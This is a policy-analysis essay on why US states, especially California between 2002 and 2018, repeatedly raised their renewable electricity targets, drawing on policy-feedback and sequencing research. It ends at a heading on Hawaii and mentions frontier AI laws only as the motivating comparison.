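# How US states repeatedly raised renewable electricity targets, and whether frontier AI laws could tighten the same way

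## How a renewable portfolio standard works and what ratcheting means

A renewable portfolio standard (RPS) is a law that requires electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from eligible renewable sources. US standards are state laws, and although members of Congress have proposed national versions since the late 1990s, none has become law. Iowa adopted the first state standard in 1983, and most of the others date from the late 1990s and the 2000s. Many states later raised the required share, some of them several times. Over sixteen years, California raised its requirement from 20 percent renewable power to 100 percent clean power.

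California, New York and Illinois now regulate the developers of frontier models, which are AI models trained with more computation than a legal threshold (10^26 operations in the laws passed so far). Whether these laws will tighten as the electricity standards did depends on why those standards tightened. Part of the explanation is who pays under a standard, how much they pay, and who profits.

### Who must comply, and how

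The standard applies to the companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses, not to the owners of power plants. The country has more than 3,200 utilities, according to *Electricity Portfolio Standards*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, 2020). They include private companies, utilities owned by local governments and co-operatives owned by their customers. Some states set an easier target, or none, for public and co-operative utilities, which together serve about 27 percent of Americans. A 50 percent target may therefore require rather less than half of a state's electricity to be renewable.

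Each state also writes its own list of eligible sources. Wind and solar power are the main ones. Many states exclude large existing dams but accept small new hydroelectric plants. A law may also contain a carve-out, which is a part of the requirement that suppliers can meet with only one source, usually solar power. Maryland's carve-out was 6.2 percent of sales in 2024. The lists differ so much that percentages are not strictly comparable between states, as Barbose cautions in *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual data update.

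Once power enters a shared grid, nobody can trace it from a particular generator to a particular customer. Suppliers therefore prove compliance with renewable energy certificates (RECs), each of which represents one megawatt-hour of eligible generation. In the usual arrangement that Lawson describes, an administrator checks a generator's metered output and issues the matching number of certificates, each with a serial number, to the owner's account in an electronic registry. The owner can sell the certificates with the power or separately to a different buyer. After the end of the year, each supplier submits the required number of certificates, and the administrator retires them so that nobody can use them twice.

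Suppliers can often bank surplus certificates for later years. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Compliance Procedures for Retail Electricity Suppliers*, a supplier can use surplus certificates in the next two years, up to 30 percent of what it needed in the year the plants produced the power (10 percent for solar certificates). Banking smooths out differences between good and bad years. It also lets some suppliers meet a rising target for a while with banked certificates, without any new construction.

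Many states also let a supplier pay a fee, called an alternative compliance payment, for each certificate it lacks. The fee caps the cost of the scheme, because no supplier will pay $50 for a certificate when a $40 fee satisfies the law. In New England, certificates sell for close to $40, just under the fee that the region's larger states charge.

The level of the fee matters as much as the percentage, as Massachusetts shows. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, the state's main requirement started at 1 percent in 2003, reached 16 percent in 2020 and 30 percent in 2026, and rises to 40 percent in 2030 and by one point a year after that. The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Notices and Updates* page lists the fee at $71.57 per megawatt-hour in 2020 and $40 from 2023 on. Multiplying the fee by the percentage gives the most the requirement could cost a supplier, leaving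 aside the solar carve-outs, which have higher fees. Although the requirement nearly doubled between 2020 and 2026, this maximum rose only from about 1.15 cents to 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour sold.

A low fee can also leave a target unmet without anyone breaking the law. Delaware and Maryland have large certificate shortfalls, which Barbose attributes to fees below those of other states in their region. Suppliers there pay the fee instead of buying certificates, which counts as compliance. If the fee is low enough, a state can raise its required percentage and change very little.

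### What a higher target costs

A utility that sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year needs 2 million certificates to meet a 20 percent standard. At $25 each, they cost $50 million, or half a cent per kilowatt-hour sold. If the standard rises to 60 percent, the utility needs 6 million certificates, which cost $150 million at the same price. The certificate price would have to fall to about $8.33 to keep the total at $50 million.

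| Required share | Certificates needed | Cost per kWh sold at $40 | At $25 | At $8.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2 million | 0.80 cents | 0.50 cents | 0.17 cents |
| 60 percent | 6 million | 2.40 cents | 1.50 cents | 0.50 cents |

The cost per unit of electricity sold is the required share times the certificate price, so the politics of a higher target depend on that price. A higher target pushes the price up by increasing demand for certificates. Cheaper wind and solar power pushes it down, because a developer who can make enough money from selling electricity alone needs little or nothing extra from certificates.

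The $25 in the example is close to the price at the end of 2025 in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. Prices there fell by about $10 over the year, partly because New Jersey froze its 2026 target at the 2025 level. Suppliers in neighboring states buy from the same pool of certificates, so one legislature's decision changed the cost of meeting the other states' standards. Barbose estimates that compliance costs average roughly 5 percent of retail electricity bills across all states with data, with seven states under 1 percent and four above 10 percent. These figures leave out the wider benefits and some of the wider costs, and only some of the states with traditional monopoly utilities have usable estimates.

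### Clean electricity standards and the national count

A clean electricity standard (CES) is a similar law that accepts more sources, typically adding nuclear power and fossil-fuel plants that capture their carbon. A few states (Colorado, Nevada, North Carolina and Oregon) instead require a cut in the power sector's emissions, and Barbose counts these laws as clean electricity standards too.

Because the list of eligible sources is longer under a CES, a given percentage can require less new supply than it would under an RPS. Nearly all of the growth required by RPS laws must come from new eligible supply, whereas existing plants, mainly reactors and large dams, could meet about half of the growth required by CES laws. In a state that already has such plants, the step from a 60 percent RPS to a 100 percent CES is smaller than it looks. Few CES targets have taken effect so far, and there is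 little record of compliance.

As of April 2026, Barbose counts 27 states plus the District of Columbia with an RPS and 16 states with a 100 percent CES, most of which have both. Sixteen of the RPS laws have final targets of at least 50 percent of sales, and four require 100 percent. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Renewable energy explained Portfolio standards* lists 28 states plus the District with an RPS as of December 2025, and 11 with a CES or a clean-energy goal. Arizona's repeal of its standard probably explains the one-state difference in the RPS counts. The CES counts seem to differ because of definitions, given how Barbose treats emission standards.

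States have not all tightened their standards. Some still have older targets of roughly 15 to 25 percent, with deadlines between 2015 and 2025, while others have moved to 50 percent or more by the early 2030s or mid-century. State legislators have introduced 187 bills on these standards since January 2025, and fewer than one in ten passed. Some changes in that period strengthened the standards and others weakened them. Maine extended its targets to 2040, while Connecticut cut its main requirement and North Carolina dropped an interim target for 2030 but kept the one for 2050. An explanation of why targets rose must also account for the states that kept or lowered theirs.

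### Three explanations for repeated tightening

Ratcheting means tightening a rule repeatedly, with each step making the next one easier to adopt or harder to reverse. The yearly climb in Massachusetts from 27 to 30 to 33 percent is not an example, because it follows a schedule already in the rules. A state that raises its target three times for unrelated reasons has not ratcheted either. Lawmakers can make tightening automatic with a trigger that raises the target once certificates become cheap enough. Lawson points out that companies might then hold back from useful investments to avoid setting off the trigger.

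Rising percentages alone therefore don't show what caused the increases. One possible cause is policy feedback, in which an existing law affects later politics by strengthening, weakening or provoking particular groups. The first standard creates business for wind and solar developers and their suppliers, who hire people, join trade associations and lobby for the next bill. Utilities that have signed long contracts may stop opposing increases. If so, the hearing records for a second or third increase should show beneficiaries of the first one arguing for it and some former opponents no longer objecting. States with a working standard should also adopt stronger requirements more readily than states with similar politics, wind and sun but no standard. Feedback can also weaken support for a law. If the law hurts an organized industry and builds little locally, its opponents may end up stronger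 than its supporters.

States may instead have been responding to one another. In competitive ratcheting, each state tries to match or exceed the rest, for investment or prestige. This is one form of policy diffusion, the spread of a policy among governments through learning, imitation or competition. The forms are easy to confuse; a legislature that copies a neighbor's bill because the neighbor's power supply stayed reliable is learning rather than competing. Evidence for competition would be a target set just above a rival's, sponsors who name the rival while arguing for the target, and timing that follows the rival's move more closely than it follows elections or prices. Researchers have looked for such patterns statistically, but adoptions clustered in time do not by themselves show whether states were competing.

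The clustering of target increases in time doesn't settle whether a state's earlier law or its neighbors' laws led to them, because a common cause would also produce clustering. Solar panels became cheaper everywhere at once, and a national election can change party control in several state capitols on the same night. If such causes explain the increases, earlier and neighboring laws don't matter. States with no previous standard should then adopt high targets at about the same time as states that already had one, and targets should come under threat when party control of the state government changes again.

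The national figures partly support the common-cause explanation. Renewable generation other than hydropower grew by 836 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2025, and Barbose estimates that the standards required about 40 percent of that growth. In Texas and the Midwest, growth far exceeded what the laws required. The share of new renewable capacity linked to these laws fell from 60 or 70 percent in earlier years to 34 percent in 2025. But Barbose declines to treat these figures as a measure of how much growth the laws caused. Some of the growth that no law required may have depended on an industry that the laws helped build.

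That last point makes the explanations hard to separate. If mandates in many places together made solar power cheap, the fall in cost is feedback from the mandates as a group, but any one place experiences it as a cause shared with the others. A small state's own standard had almost no effect on the world price of panels. It could create local companies, contracts and expertise, so those are the places to look for feedback within a single state. Comparing two states helps most when they had the same prices and the same party in power but started with different laws. With fewer than thirty standards in force, there are not many such pairs.

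### How an early policy can clear the way for a stricter one

The fullest account of the feedback explanation comes from research on climate policy in general. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) describes policy sequencing, which means adopting early measures that remove the obstacles to stricter later ones. The longer discussion paper behind that article, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), lays out the model. Several barriers each limit how strict a policy can be, and the lowest limit is the one that binds. An early policy that loosens the binding barrier allows the next policy to be stricter, but only up to the next-lowest limit. Loosening any other barrier has no immediate effect on how strict a policy can be.

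Pahle and colleagues group the barriers under four headings, and cost is the most obvious. Early support for a young technology creates a market in which manufacturers and installers learn, and prices fall. The median installed price of large solar plants in the United States fell almost 60 percent between 2007–9 and 2015. A policy's design can also raise costs. Germany paid renewable generators fixed prices and set no limit on how much they could build, and the surcharge on electricity bills that funded this rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. After a public outcry, the government reformed the scheme and moved towards auctions. Pahle and colleagues think it very likely that the reforms kept the expansion going.

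A strict policy usually puts its costs on a few well-organized companies and spreads its benefits thinly over everyone else, so only the losers organize. An early policy can change this by giving concentrated benefits to new companies, which then have a reason to defend it. It can also reduce opposition by exempting some companies from its costs. By 2016 Germany had exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from at least part of the surcharge. Such exemptions raise costs for other customers, who have to make up what the exempt companies do not pay.

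Institutions and governance are a barrier when agencies lack the staff or knowledge to run a demanding program, or when the political system lets one hostile office block it. Germany's environment ministry had little experience of energy policy when it took on a modest renewable-power law in 1991. It learned by running that law and used what it learned to design the much larger act of 2000. Two years later, the environment minister won formal authority over renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had long favored the established industry. The transfer ended the economics ministry's informal veto.

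Free riding is the remaining barrier. A state that cuts emissions bears the cost while the whole world shares the benefit, and businesses may move to places with looser rules. Governments can respond with joint programs or payments to reluctant partners. Markets can also help. A standard in one state funds wind and solar projects in neighboring states that sell power into it, and those projects may create supporters for similar laws there. Pahle and colleagues call this "reverse leakage". Through it, feedback from an electricity standard can cross state lines without any rivalry between governments.

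Lawmakers should judge a first law partly by the political support it builds. *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, argues that the first stage of climate policy is in some ways the hardest because the threatened industries are already powerful and the future beneficiaries barely exist. It recommends that early policy focus on building new interest groups and winning over existing ones.

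The same mechanism can also block a stricter policy or keep a bad one in place. Groups that benefit from the first policy may resist the next one if it would give them less generous support, and there are signs that Germany's renewable industry has opposed a stricter carbon price for this reason. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) raises the related worry that companies will get more money than the policy needs to pay them, and that the country will be stuck with an expensive approach.

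Pahle and colleagues set a fair standard of proof for their framework. One must show that a barrier existed, exactly how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and that a stricter policy resulted. They concede that these links are very hard to demonstrate. They chose Germany and California as their two cases because both were leaders in climate policy, and both had raised their renewable targets well above an initial 20 percent. Two successes can illustrate the mechanism, but finding out how often similar early policies failed to lead to stricter ones would require studying the states whose targets stalled or were dropped.

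In a wider test, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, sorted the national climate policies of the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters into eight types of instrument across six sectors, and compared the order in which countries adopted them. In 12 of the 15 countries in the sample that had adopted a carbon price by the end of 2020, the price tended to come after every other type of instrument. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used, on average, about 11 more combinations of instrument and sector (out of a possible 48) than countries that had not. Countries with more earlier policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result is less certain and depends more on which countries are in the sample.

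This pattern would appear if early policies cleared the way for later ones, but it could also have other causes. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies first to ease the transition, in which case the later policy explains the earlier ones. The link between existing policies and adoption also weakens once the statistics account for differences between countries, such as wealth and fossil-fuel reserves, so some of the link reflects traits that make a country more likely to adopt both. Linsenmeier and colleagues therefore do not treat the relationship as necessarily causal. They also found that later adopters needed fewer prior policies than early ones, which fits with two competing explanations, falling technology costs and countries copying each other. The study concerns the order of different instruments, such as subsidies before carbon prices, not the repeated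 tightening of a single rule. It also excludes policies below the national level, so its data include no US state's renewable standard.

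## California: from 20 percent to 100 percent

Pahle and colleagues used California as one of two places to illustrate policy sequencing, and California's legislators have voted on renewable targets often enough to allow a closer test. Between 2002 and 2018 they passed five laws that set or tightened a target. A sixth, Senate Bill (SB) 1020 in 2022, added interim targets on the way to 100 percent. The table also includes one of the two bills that the governor vetoed in 2009.

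| Bill | Target | Senate vote | Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1078 (2002) | 20 percent by 2017 | 24–11 | 55–23 |
| SB 107 (2006) | 20 percent by 2010 | 25–14 | 51–28 |
| SB 14 (2009, vetoed) | 33 percent by 2020 | 22–13 | 49–28 |
| SB X1-2 (2011) | 33 percent by 2020 | 26–11 | 55–19 |
| SB 350 (2015) | 50 percent by 2030 | 26–14 | 52–27 |
| SB 100 (2018) | 60 percent by 2030, 100 percent clean by 2045 | 25–13 | 44–33 |

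The Senate vote on SB 107 dates from 2005, before the Assembly amended the bill. Majorities did not grow as the program matured. The winning margin in the Assembly fell from 32 votes in 2002 to 11 in 2018. Resistance may still have weakened, since each new law required more than the one before, but the record of who lobbied for and against the bills is clearer evidence of that.

### Speeding up the first target

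Byron Sher, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1078 in February 2001, during an electricity crisis that had brought rolling blackouts, and Governor Gray Davis signed it in September 2002. The law required retail sellers to increase their renewable purchases by at least 1 percent of sales a year until they reached 20 percent, by the end of 2017 at the latest. About 10 percent of the state's electricity was already renewable. According to the New Rules Project's *Renewable Portfolio Standard*, no US state had adopted a stricter standard. The bill file *Renewable Energy* shows that every Democrat who voted supported the bill, as did seven Assembly Republicans.

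The utilities opposed the target. In *California's Renewable Portfolio Standard*, Ken Alex recalls them saying they could not meet it. Alex is not a neutral witness, because he was senior policy adviser to Governor Jerry Brown, who signed three of the later increases.

The law protected the utilities from much of the risk. A charge on customers' bills paid for the part of a new contract's price that exceeded a market benchmark, and when that money ran out, the utilities did not have to buy more. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the private utilities, approved each utility's purchasing plan in advance and gave up the right to judge afterwards whether purchases under the plan were reasonable. City-owned utilities set their own targets.

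CPUC had six months to write rules on prices, bids and compliance. Sixteen months later it had not adopted them and was approving contracts without clear rules, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2004). Yet in the 2003 Energy Action Plan, CPUC, the Energy Commission (the state's energy planning agency) and a third agency had already pledged to reach 20 percent by 2010, seven years early. By August 2004 Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican who had replaced Davis, had endorsed that date and proposed 33 percent by 2020. The first standard had barely begun to operate, so an industry built by it cannot have been behind these proposals.

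Both houses passed a bill in 2004 to move the deadline to 2010, but it did not become law. SB 107, by Democratic senator Joe Simitian, made the change in 2006. By then Southern California Edison got 18 percent of its power from eligible sources, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) 13 percent, and San Diego Gas & Electric only 5.5 percent, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2006). Edison and PG&E seemed able to reach 20 percent by 2010, but San Diego Gas & Electric lacked the transmission lines to bring in more eligible power.

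All three utilities opposed the bill, although San Diego's did so through its parent company, Sempra. The power companies Calpine and Constellation also opposed it. The committee's analysis lists six supporters. Only one, the Independent Energy Producers, was a trade association for companies that sold renewable power. The others were environmental groups, a consumer group and a water utility.

Several of the bill's provisions addressed San Diego's problem. A supplier could now count renewable power delivered anywhere in California, even outside its own territory. CPUC had to consider a lack of transmission when a supplier missed its target, and it could let suppliers use certificates bought separately from the power. Some plants in other states also became eligible if they delivered electricity to California. CPUC believed it could impose the 2010 deadline without a new law, so the legislature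 was partly confirming what the agencies already intended to do.

### Thirty-three percent, first by order and then by law

Senator Joe Simitian's first bill for 33 percent passed the Senate in 2007 but never became law, according to his *SB 411* page. In November 2008 Schwarzenegger issued an executive order requiring all retail sellers to reach 33 percent by 2020. Democratic legislators wanted the target in a statute, and in September 2009 they passed SB 14 and a companion bill, AB 64. SB 14 would also have bound the publicly owned utilities, according to the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2009). Only one Republican senator voted for SB 14, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*.

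The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2010) shows that Schwarzenegger vetoed SB 14 on October 11, 2009. He vetoed AB 64 the same day. The dispute was over the bills' limits on renewable power from other states, not the size of the target. The governor's office called the bills "protectionist schemes", according to the Washington Examiner's *Calif. gov to veto renewable energy bills*. The Independent Energy Producers, whose members supplied 80 percent of the state's renewable power, also opposed the bills, although they had wanted a higher standard.

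The utilities had become less hostile by this point. Some backed the 33 percent bills and some did not, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in SEJ's *Schwarzenegger Orders More Renewable Energy His Way* (2009). Senator Joe Simitian's press release, *Environmentalists and Utilities Call on Governor to Sign 33% Renewable Energy Bills* (2009), slightly overstates the agreement by listing the private utilities among the supporters, alongside Los Angeles's city-owned utility, unions, environmentalists, consumer advocates and developers.

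Instead of signing the bills, Schwarzenegger ordered the Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, to write rules by July 2010 for a 33 percent target, according to Power Magazine's *Schwarzenegger to Veto Bills for Calif. RPS Increase*. An order is easier to undo than a statute. Legal Planet's *Arnold Schwarzenegger Climate Hypocrite* (2009) pointed out that any later governor could repeal the order alone, and mentioned Meg Whitman, who became the Republican candidate for governor in 2010.

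Whitman lost to Jerry Brown, a Democrat, which removed the threat of a veto. Brown signed SB X1-2 in April 2011 (X1 marks a special session of the legislature). Seven Republicans voted for it and two Democratic senators voted against it, according to the bill file *California Renewable Energy Resources Act (SB X 1-2)*.

The Senate debate contains the most direct evidence that jobs changed a vote. Sharon Runner, a Republican, had voted against SB 107 as an Assembly member in 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *California Senate OKs renewable energy bill* (2011) reported that she crossed party lines in 2011 to support the 33 percent bill, predicting that many of the solar and wind jobs would go to the desert part of her district, where unemployment was high. Roderick Wright, a Democrat who had co-authored the 2002 law, moved the other way, warning that a 33 percent requirement could raise electricity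 bills by 15 to 20 percent. CPUC had estimated that the necessary plants and power lines might require $115 billion of investment.

Suppliers were behind schedule when the legislature made this increase. In 2009, a year before the 20 percent deadline, renewable sources supplied 11.6 percent of the state's electricity, according to the California Energy Commission's *California Renewable Energy Overview and Programs*. That figure includes utilities that the deadline did not cover, but the three big private utilities together also missed the 20 percent target. SB X1-2 gave suppliers more time, requiring them to average 20 percent over 2011 to 2013, then reach 25 percent by the end of 2016 and 33 percent by the end of 2020. It also cancelled the earlier shortfalls of any supplier that had reached 14 percent in 2010, in a clause still present in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 100*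 (2018).

The move from 20 to 33 percent was a larger change for the publicly owned utilities, which now serve about 26 percent of the state's demand, because they had been free to set their own targets. The state also kept its preference for local power. The CPUC's published rules require most suppliers to get a minimum share of their certificates from plants that connect directly to the California grid or schedule power into it, and they limit the use of certificates sold without any power. This gave developers in California some protection from cheaper competitors elsewhere.

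### Fifty percent with the utilities' support

Brown proposed a 50 percent target in his inaugural address of January 2015, and Kevin de León, the Democratic leader of the Senate, wrote it into SB 350. According to LegiScan's *CA SB350*, both houses gave final approval on September 11. The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2015) shows that Brown signed the bill on October 7. The law set interim targets of 40 percent for 2024 and 45 percent for 2027. It also required suppliers to get at least 65 percent of their renewable power through contracts of ten years or more, which made it easier for developers to finance new plants.

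Conditions had improved a lot since 2011. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that supported the bill, cited CPUC's finding that the utilities were on track for 33 percent or well ahead, at a lower cost than expected. NRDC's *California Legislature Passes Bill Setting Target of 50 Percent Renewables by 2030* also cites a poll in which 82 percent of residents favored the new target. The utilities supported the bill, according to Alex, who wrote in 2018 that San Diego Gas & Electric had already reached 40 percent. The company had been at 5.5 percent when SB 107 passed.

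Brown and de León had also wanted SB 350 to require a 50 percent cut in petroleum use in vehicles. The oil industry campaigned against that part, some Democrats in the Assembly refused to vote for it, and the sponsors dropped it. The legislators, the governor and the year were the same for both targets, so general enthusiasm for climate policy cannot explain why only the electricity target passed. Power companies could meet their target by signing contracts and charging customers for them. Oil companies would have lost sales, and no industry selling a substitute was yet large enough to counter them.

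### Sixty percent renewable, then 100 percent clean

De León introduced SB 100 in January 2017, less than two years after Hawaii adopted a 100 percent renewable law. The Assembly did not pass it until August 2018, and on the final day the bill was at first four votes short, according to Courthouse News' *Deadline for All Green Energy by 2045 Clears California Assembly*. The bill file *100% Renewables (SB 100)* shows that only one Republican in either house voted for the bill and nine Assembly Democrats voted against it. Brown signed it on September 10, 2018.

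The law raised the 2030 requirement from 50 to 60 percent. Earlier targets rose less, by four points to 44 percent for 2024 and by seven points to 52 percent for 2027. Suppliers could still ask CPUC to excuse a shortfall if they lacked transmission, permits delayed their projects or electric vehicles pushed up demand unexpectedly. The August 2018 version of the bill also let publicly owned utilities qualify for a reduced renewable requirement if they got more than 40 percent of their sales from hydropower, down from 50 percent under the old law.

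The 100 percent target for 2045 is not directly comparable to the other targets because it is a clean electricity standard, which also counts power from large dams and nuclear reactors. Large dams alone supplied 9.2 percent of the state's electricity in 2009, so California had already closed part of the gap between 60 and 100 percent when the law passed.

The 100 percent target also differs in legal force from the 60 percent requirement. The 60 percent requirement applies to each supplier, and CPUC must penalize one that misses it without a valid excuse. The 100 percent target is state policy that agencies must build into their planning. SB 1020 added interim targets of 90 percent by 2035 and 95 percent by 2040, and moved the deadline for power bought for state agencies to 2035. The interim targets are in the planning section of the code, not the section with supplier quotas and penalties,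 although the Western Interstate Energy Board calls them binding. Barbose cautions more generally that clean electricity targets may not always bind suppliers the way renewable standards do.

Measured on a single scale, California's target therefore rose from 20 to 60 percent, which is still a tripling in sixteen years. Along the way, the state also brought a deadline forward and covered more utilities. The move to 100 percent may prove just as demanding, because the last hours of fossil-fuel power are the hardest to replace, but unlike the earlier laws, the 100 percent target did not commit any supplier to a particular purchase.

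### How much did falling prices matter?

Prices for new renewable contracts in California peaked in 2007 and then fell by an average of 7.1 percent a year to 2025, after inflation, according to CPUC's *Cost and Cost Savings of the RPS Program* (2026). That compounds to a fall of almost three-quarters over eighteen years. Contract prices for large solar farms fell faster than the average, and by 2015 they were 62 percent below their 2007 level, according to NRDC. The average price of a new contract rose from 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023 to 8.1 cents in 2024, then fell to 6.1 cents in 2025.

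In 2025 renewable power cost the large private utilities an average of 10.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 7.8 cents for their other power. CPUC attributes the high renewable figure mainly to contracts signed between 2007 and 2016, which customers are still paying for. It considers the comparison imperfect because renewable plants probably also lowered the price of the other power by reducing demand for gas. By 2015, however, new contracts were cheap, and their price matters more to a legislator considering a higher target than the average price of old ones.

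California does not deserve most of the credit for the fall in solar prices. Alex says that German and Spanish subsidies started it, but he calls California and its standard "the likely biggest factor worldwide". That is hard to accept, because in 2010 Germany installed about 7 gigawatts of solar panels and the whole United States installed less than 1. Factories then grew to serve the European market. Chinese manufacturers expanded fastest, with plentiful loans from state-owned banks, and by 2011 they were making more than half of the world's panels. Supply outgrew demand, and prices collapsed worldwide.

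California itself helped lower costs other than the price of panels and made utilities more willing to buy renewable power. Alex describes utilities, regulators and the grid operator learning to run a system with more wind and solar power, while developers learned to build medium and large projects. Buying panels on the world market would not have given them this experience.

The timing of the increases also limits how much cheap solar panels can explain. The legislature moved the 20 percent deadline forward in 2006, before contract prices peaked. It adopted the 33 percent target in 2011, when utilities were still signing contracts at well above today's prices. Simitian argued at the time that renewable prices were heading down, so expectations of lower prices may have helped, but opponents could point to large and immediate costs. Falling prices are a much better explanation for the increases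 of 2015 and 2018. By then utilities were also ahead of their targets, which they had not been in 2006 or 2011.

### Who came to support the standard

By 2011, Simitian had gained the support of many businesses that stood to win contracts. The committee's list for SB 107 has six supporters, including one renewable trade association. The list for the 2011 law has more than forty, and over half are renewable energy companies or their trade associations, including BrightSource, First Solar, SunPower, NextEra and the state's wind association.

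Policy feedback would produce such a change, but the two lists are not perfectly comparable. The committee last checked the 2006 list in 2005, and companies may have registered their views more carefully for a larger bill. Some of the new supporters had also developed outside California. Iberdrola is Spanish, Vestas is Danish, and Schott Solar and Solar Millennium were German. European policy had helped to build these companies, and California's standard gave them a reason to lobby in Sacramento. A state can evidently gain support for its law by attracting an existing industry as well as by creating a new one.

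The opposition changed too. In 2006 it was mainly power companies. In 2011 the opponents were mostly groups whose members would pay the bills, such as manufacturers, retailers and food processors, along with the oil industry and companies that competed with the utilities to sell power. PG&E opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The other two large utilities are not on the list of opponents, and by 2015, according to Alex, the utilities were supporters.

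Utilities could change their position because they did not bear most of the cost; they recover approved contract costs from their customers. The law bars private utilities from passing on penalties, however, so a shortfall could cost their shareholders money. Utilities therefore have good reason to buy more renewable power than they need rather than risk buying too little. Because customers pay for the contracts, the arrangement also helps explain why the remaining opponents in 2011 were large customers.

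Construction unions had an obvious interest in all this building, but the records contain less about them. Simitian claimed that the 33 percent target would create 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, and his 2009 press release mentions labor groups. The 2011 list includes a union of public employees, a green-jobs coalition from the San Joaquin Valley and the Apollo Alliance, which brought unions and environmentalists together, but no construction union. The promise of jobs was part of the argument for the bill, and Runner's vote suggests that it persuaded at least one legislator, but the list does not show that building workers organized for the bill.

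### Two ballot measures

Two ballot measures also test whether the standard had built a constituency, because voters decided them directly. In November 2008, nearly two-thirds of voters rejected Proposition 7, which would have required 50 percent renewable power by 2025. PG&E and Southern California Edison paid for most of the campaign against it. NRDC, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the state's solar industry association also opposed it, saying the way it was drafted would create loopholes and shut small producers out of the market.

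The groups that had gained from the standard therefore did not support every proposal to raise it. Similarly, the Independent Energy Producers opposed the 33 percent bills in 2009 because of the rules in them, then supported SB X1-2 two years later. Businesses that depend on a law care about eligibility, contract terms and who may compete with them, and they can oppose a higher percentage if those terms are unfavorable. Seven years after Proposition 7 failed, the legislature adopted the same percentage with a later deadline, without strong opposition from utilities.

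In November 2010, Californians voted on Proposition 23, which would have suspended AB 32, the state's 2006 law on greenhouse gases, until unemployment fell to 5.5 percent or less for a full year. Unemployment was then above 12 percent. The renewable standard was a separate law, but the measure threatened the 33 percent target too, because Schwarzenegger's second order relied on the Air Resources Board's powers under AB 32. Two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, provided much of the money for the measure, but about 62 percent of voters rejected it.

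The best-known analysis of the result is *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* (2013) by Eric Biber, a Berkeley law professor and co-author of the sequencing research. Biber argued that decades of energy regulation and subsidy had created clean-energy businesses in California and changed the interests of some older companies. Those businesses and their investors helped pay for a campaign that outspent the oil companies, and PG&E joined them.

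Biber's feedback explanation fits who funded and joined the campaign against Proposition 23, but it is less certain that it explains why the measure lost. Some of the largest donations came from rich individuals such as the hedge-fund manager Tom Steyer, whose fortune did not depend on a California energy law. The same electorate also chose Brown by a wide margin, and out-of-state oil companies were easy targets. The clean-energy coalition could help defeat a direct and conspicuous attack on climate law, but it did not prevent a less visible one on the same ballot. Voters approved Proposition 26, which made it harder for the state to impose regulatory fees and which oil companies had also helped fund.

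### Agencies and party control

State agencies proposed the first two increases before the legislature acted. They made 20 percent by 2010 a goal three years before SB 107. In 2004 the Energy Commission recommended 33 percent by 2020, seven years before it became law. The later increases came from politicians, first Brown and then de León, but agency work made their case easier to argue. In 2015 supporters could cite the regulator's finding that utilities were meeting the target for less than expected, evidence that didn't exist when the first standard passed.

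Democrats controlled both houses throughout, which explains why so many bills reached the governor's desk. It explains the timing less well, because Democrats also held majorities in the years when bills failed. The governor's party mattered more. Democratic governors signed five of the six laws, and Schwarzenegger, a Republican, signed the other. He supported both higher targets in principle, but his vetoes delayed a 33 percent statute by about eighteen months. California's policy has never faced a hostile legislature and a hostile governor at the same time, so its record cannot show whether the coalition behind it would have survived that.

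### The present surplus

In 2024 suppliers together were ahead of the renewable standard, but the surplus was unevenly spread. The table's figures come from CPUC's *2025 California Renewables Portfolio Standard Annual Report* (2025) and leave out banked certificates. Community choice aggregators are local government bodies that buy power for residents in place of the private utility.

| Supplier group | Share of sales, 2024 | Renewable share, 2024 | Forecast renewable share, 2030 |
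|---|---|---|---|
| Large private utilities | 47% | 35% | 42% |
| Community choice aggregators | 36% | 73% | 46% |
| Competitive retailers | 16% | 59% | 36% |
| *State target* | | *44%* | *60%* |

Weighting each group by its sales gives an overall renewable share of about 53 percent, nine points above the 2024 target. Many of the aggregators aim to exceed the state's requirements. The three large utilities were below the target, but they had accumulated enough certificates that all three expected to comply for 2021 to 2024. In earlier years they had bought far more than they needed, and then many of their customers moved to the aggregators. Between 2016 and 2022 they held no annual auctions for renewable power.

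When legislators raised the 2024 target from 40 to 44 percent in 2018, the large utilities had already stopped seeking new renewable contracts because they had more than enough, so the increase cost them little at first. The cost rules had encouraged this earlier overbuying, which made a stricter law easier to accept, much as the sequencing argument would predict. However, customers had paid for the surplus through some expensive contracts.

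The forecasts for 2030 are well below 60 percent in every group, mainly because existing contracts will expire and suppliers have not yet signed enough new ones. Barbose nevertheless estimates that California needs very little new supply to meet its targets until the mid-2030s. The two findings are compatible because Barbose counts banked certificates and assumes that suppliers with a surplus will sell all of it to those that are short. If the aggregators keep their surplus to offer customers a greener product, other suppliers will have to build sooner.

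Building has since become harder. About 64 percent of the transmission projects that PG&E and Southern California Edison are developing are behind their original schedules, and CPUC says such delays have held up or may hold up 13.2 gigawatts of renewable and storage capacity. San Diego's shortage of power lines was the main obstacle to the 20 percent target in 2006, and CPUC now lists connecting new plants to the grid as one of the two main challenges for the 60 percent target.

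## Hawaii and the spread of 100 percent laws: did states compete?

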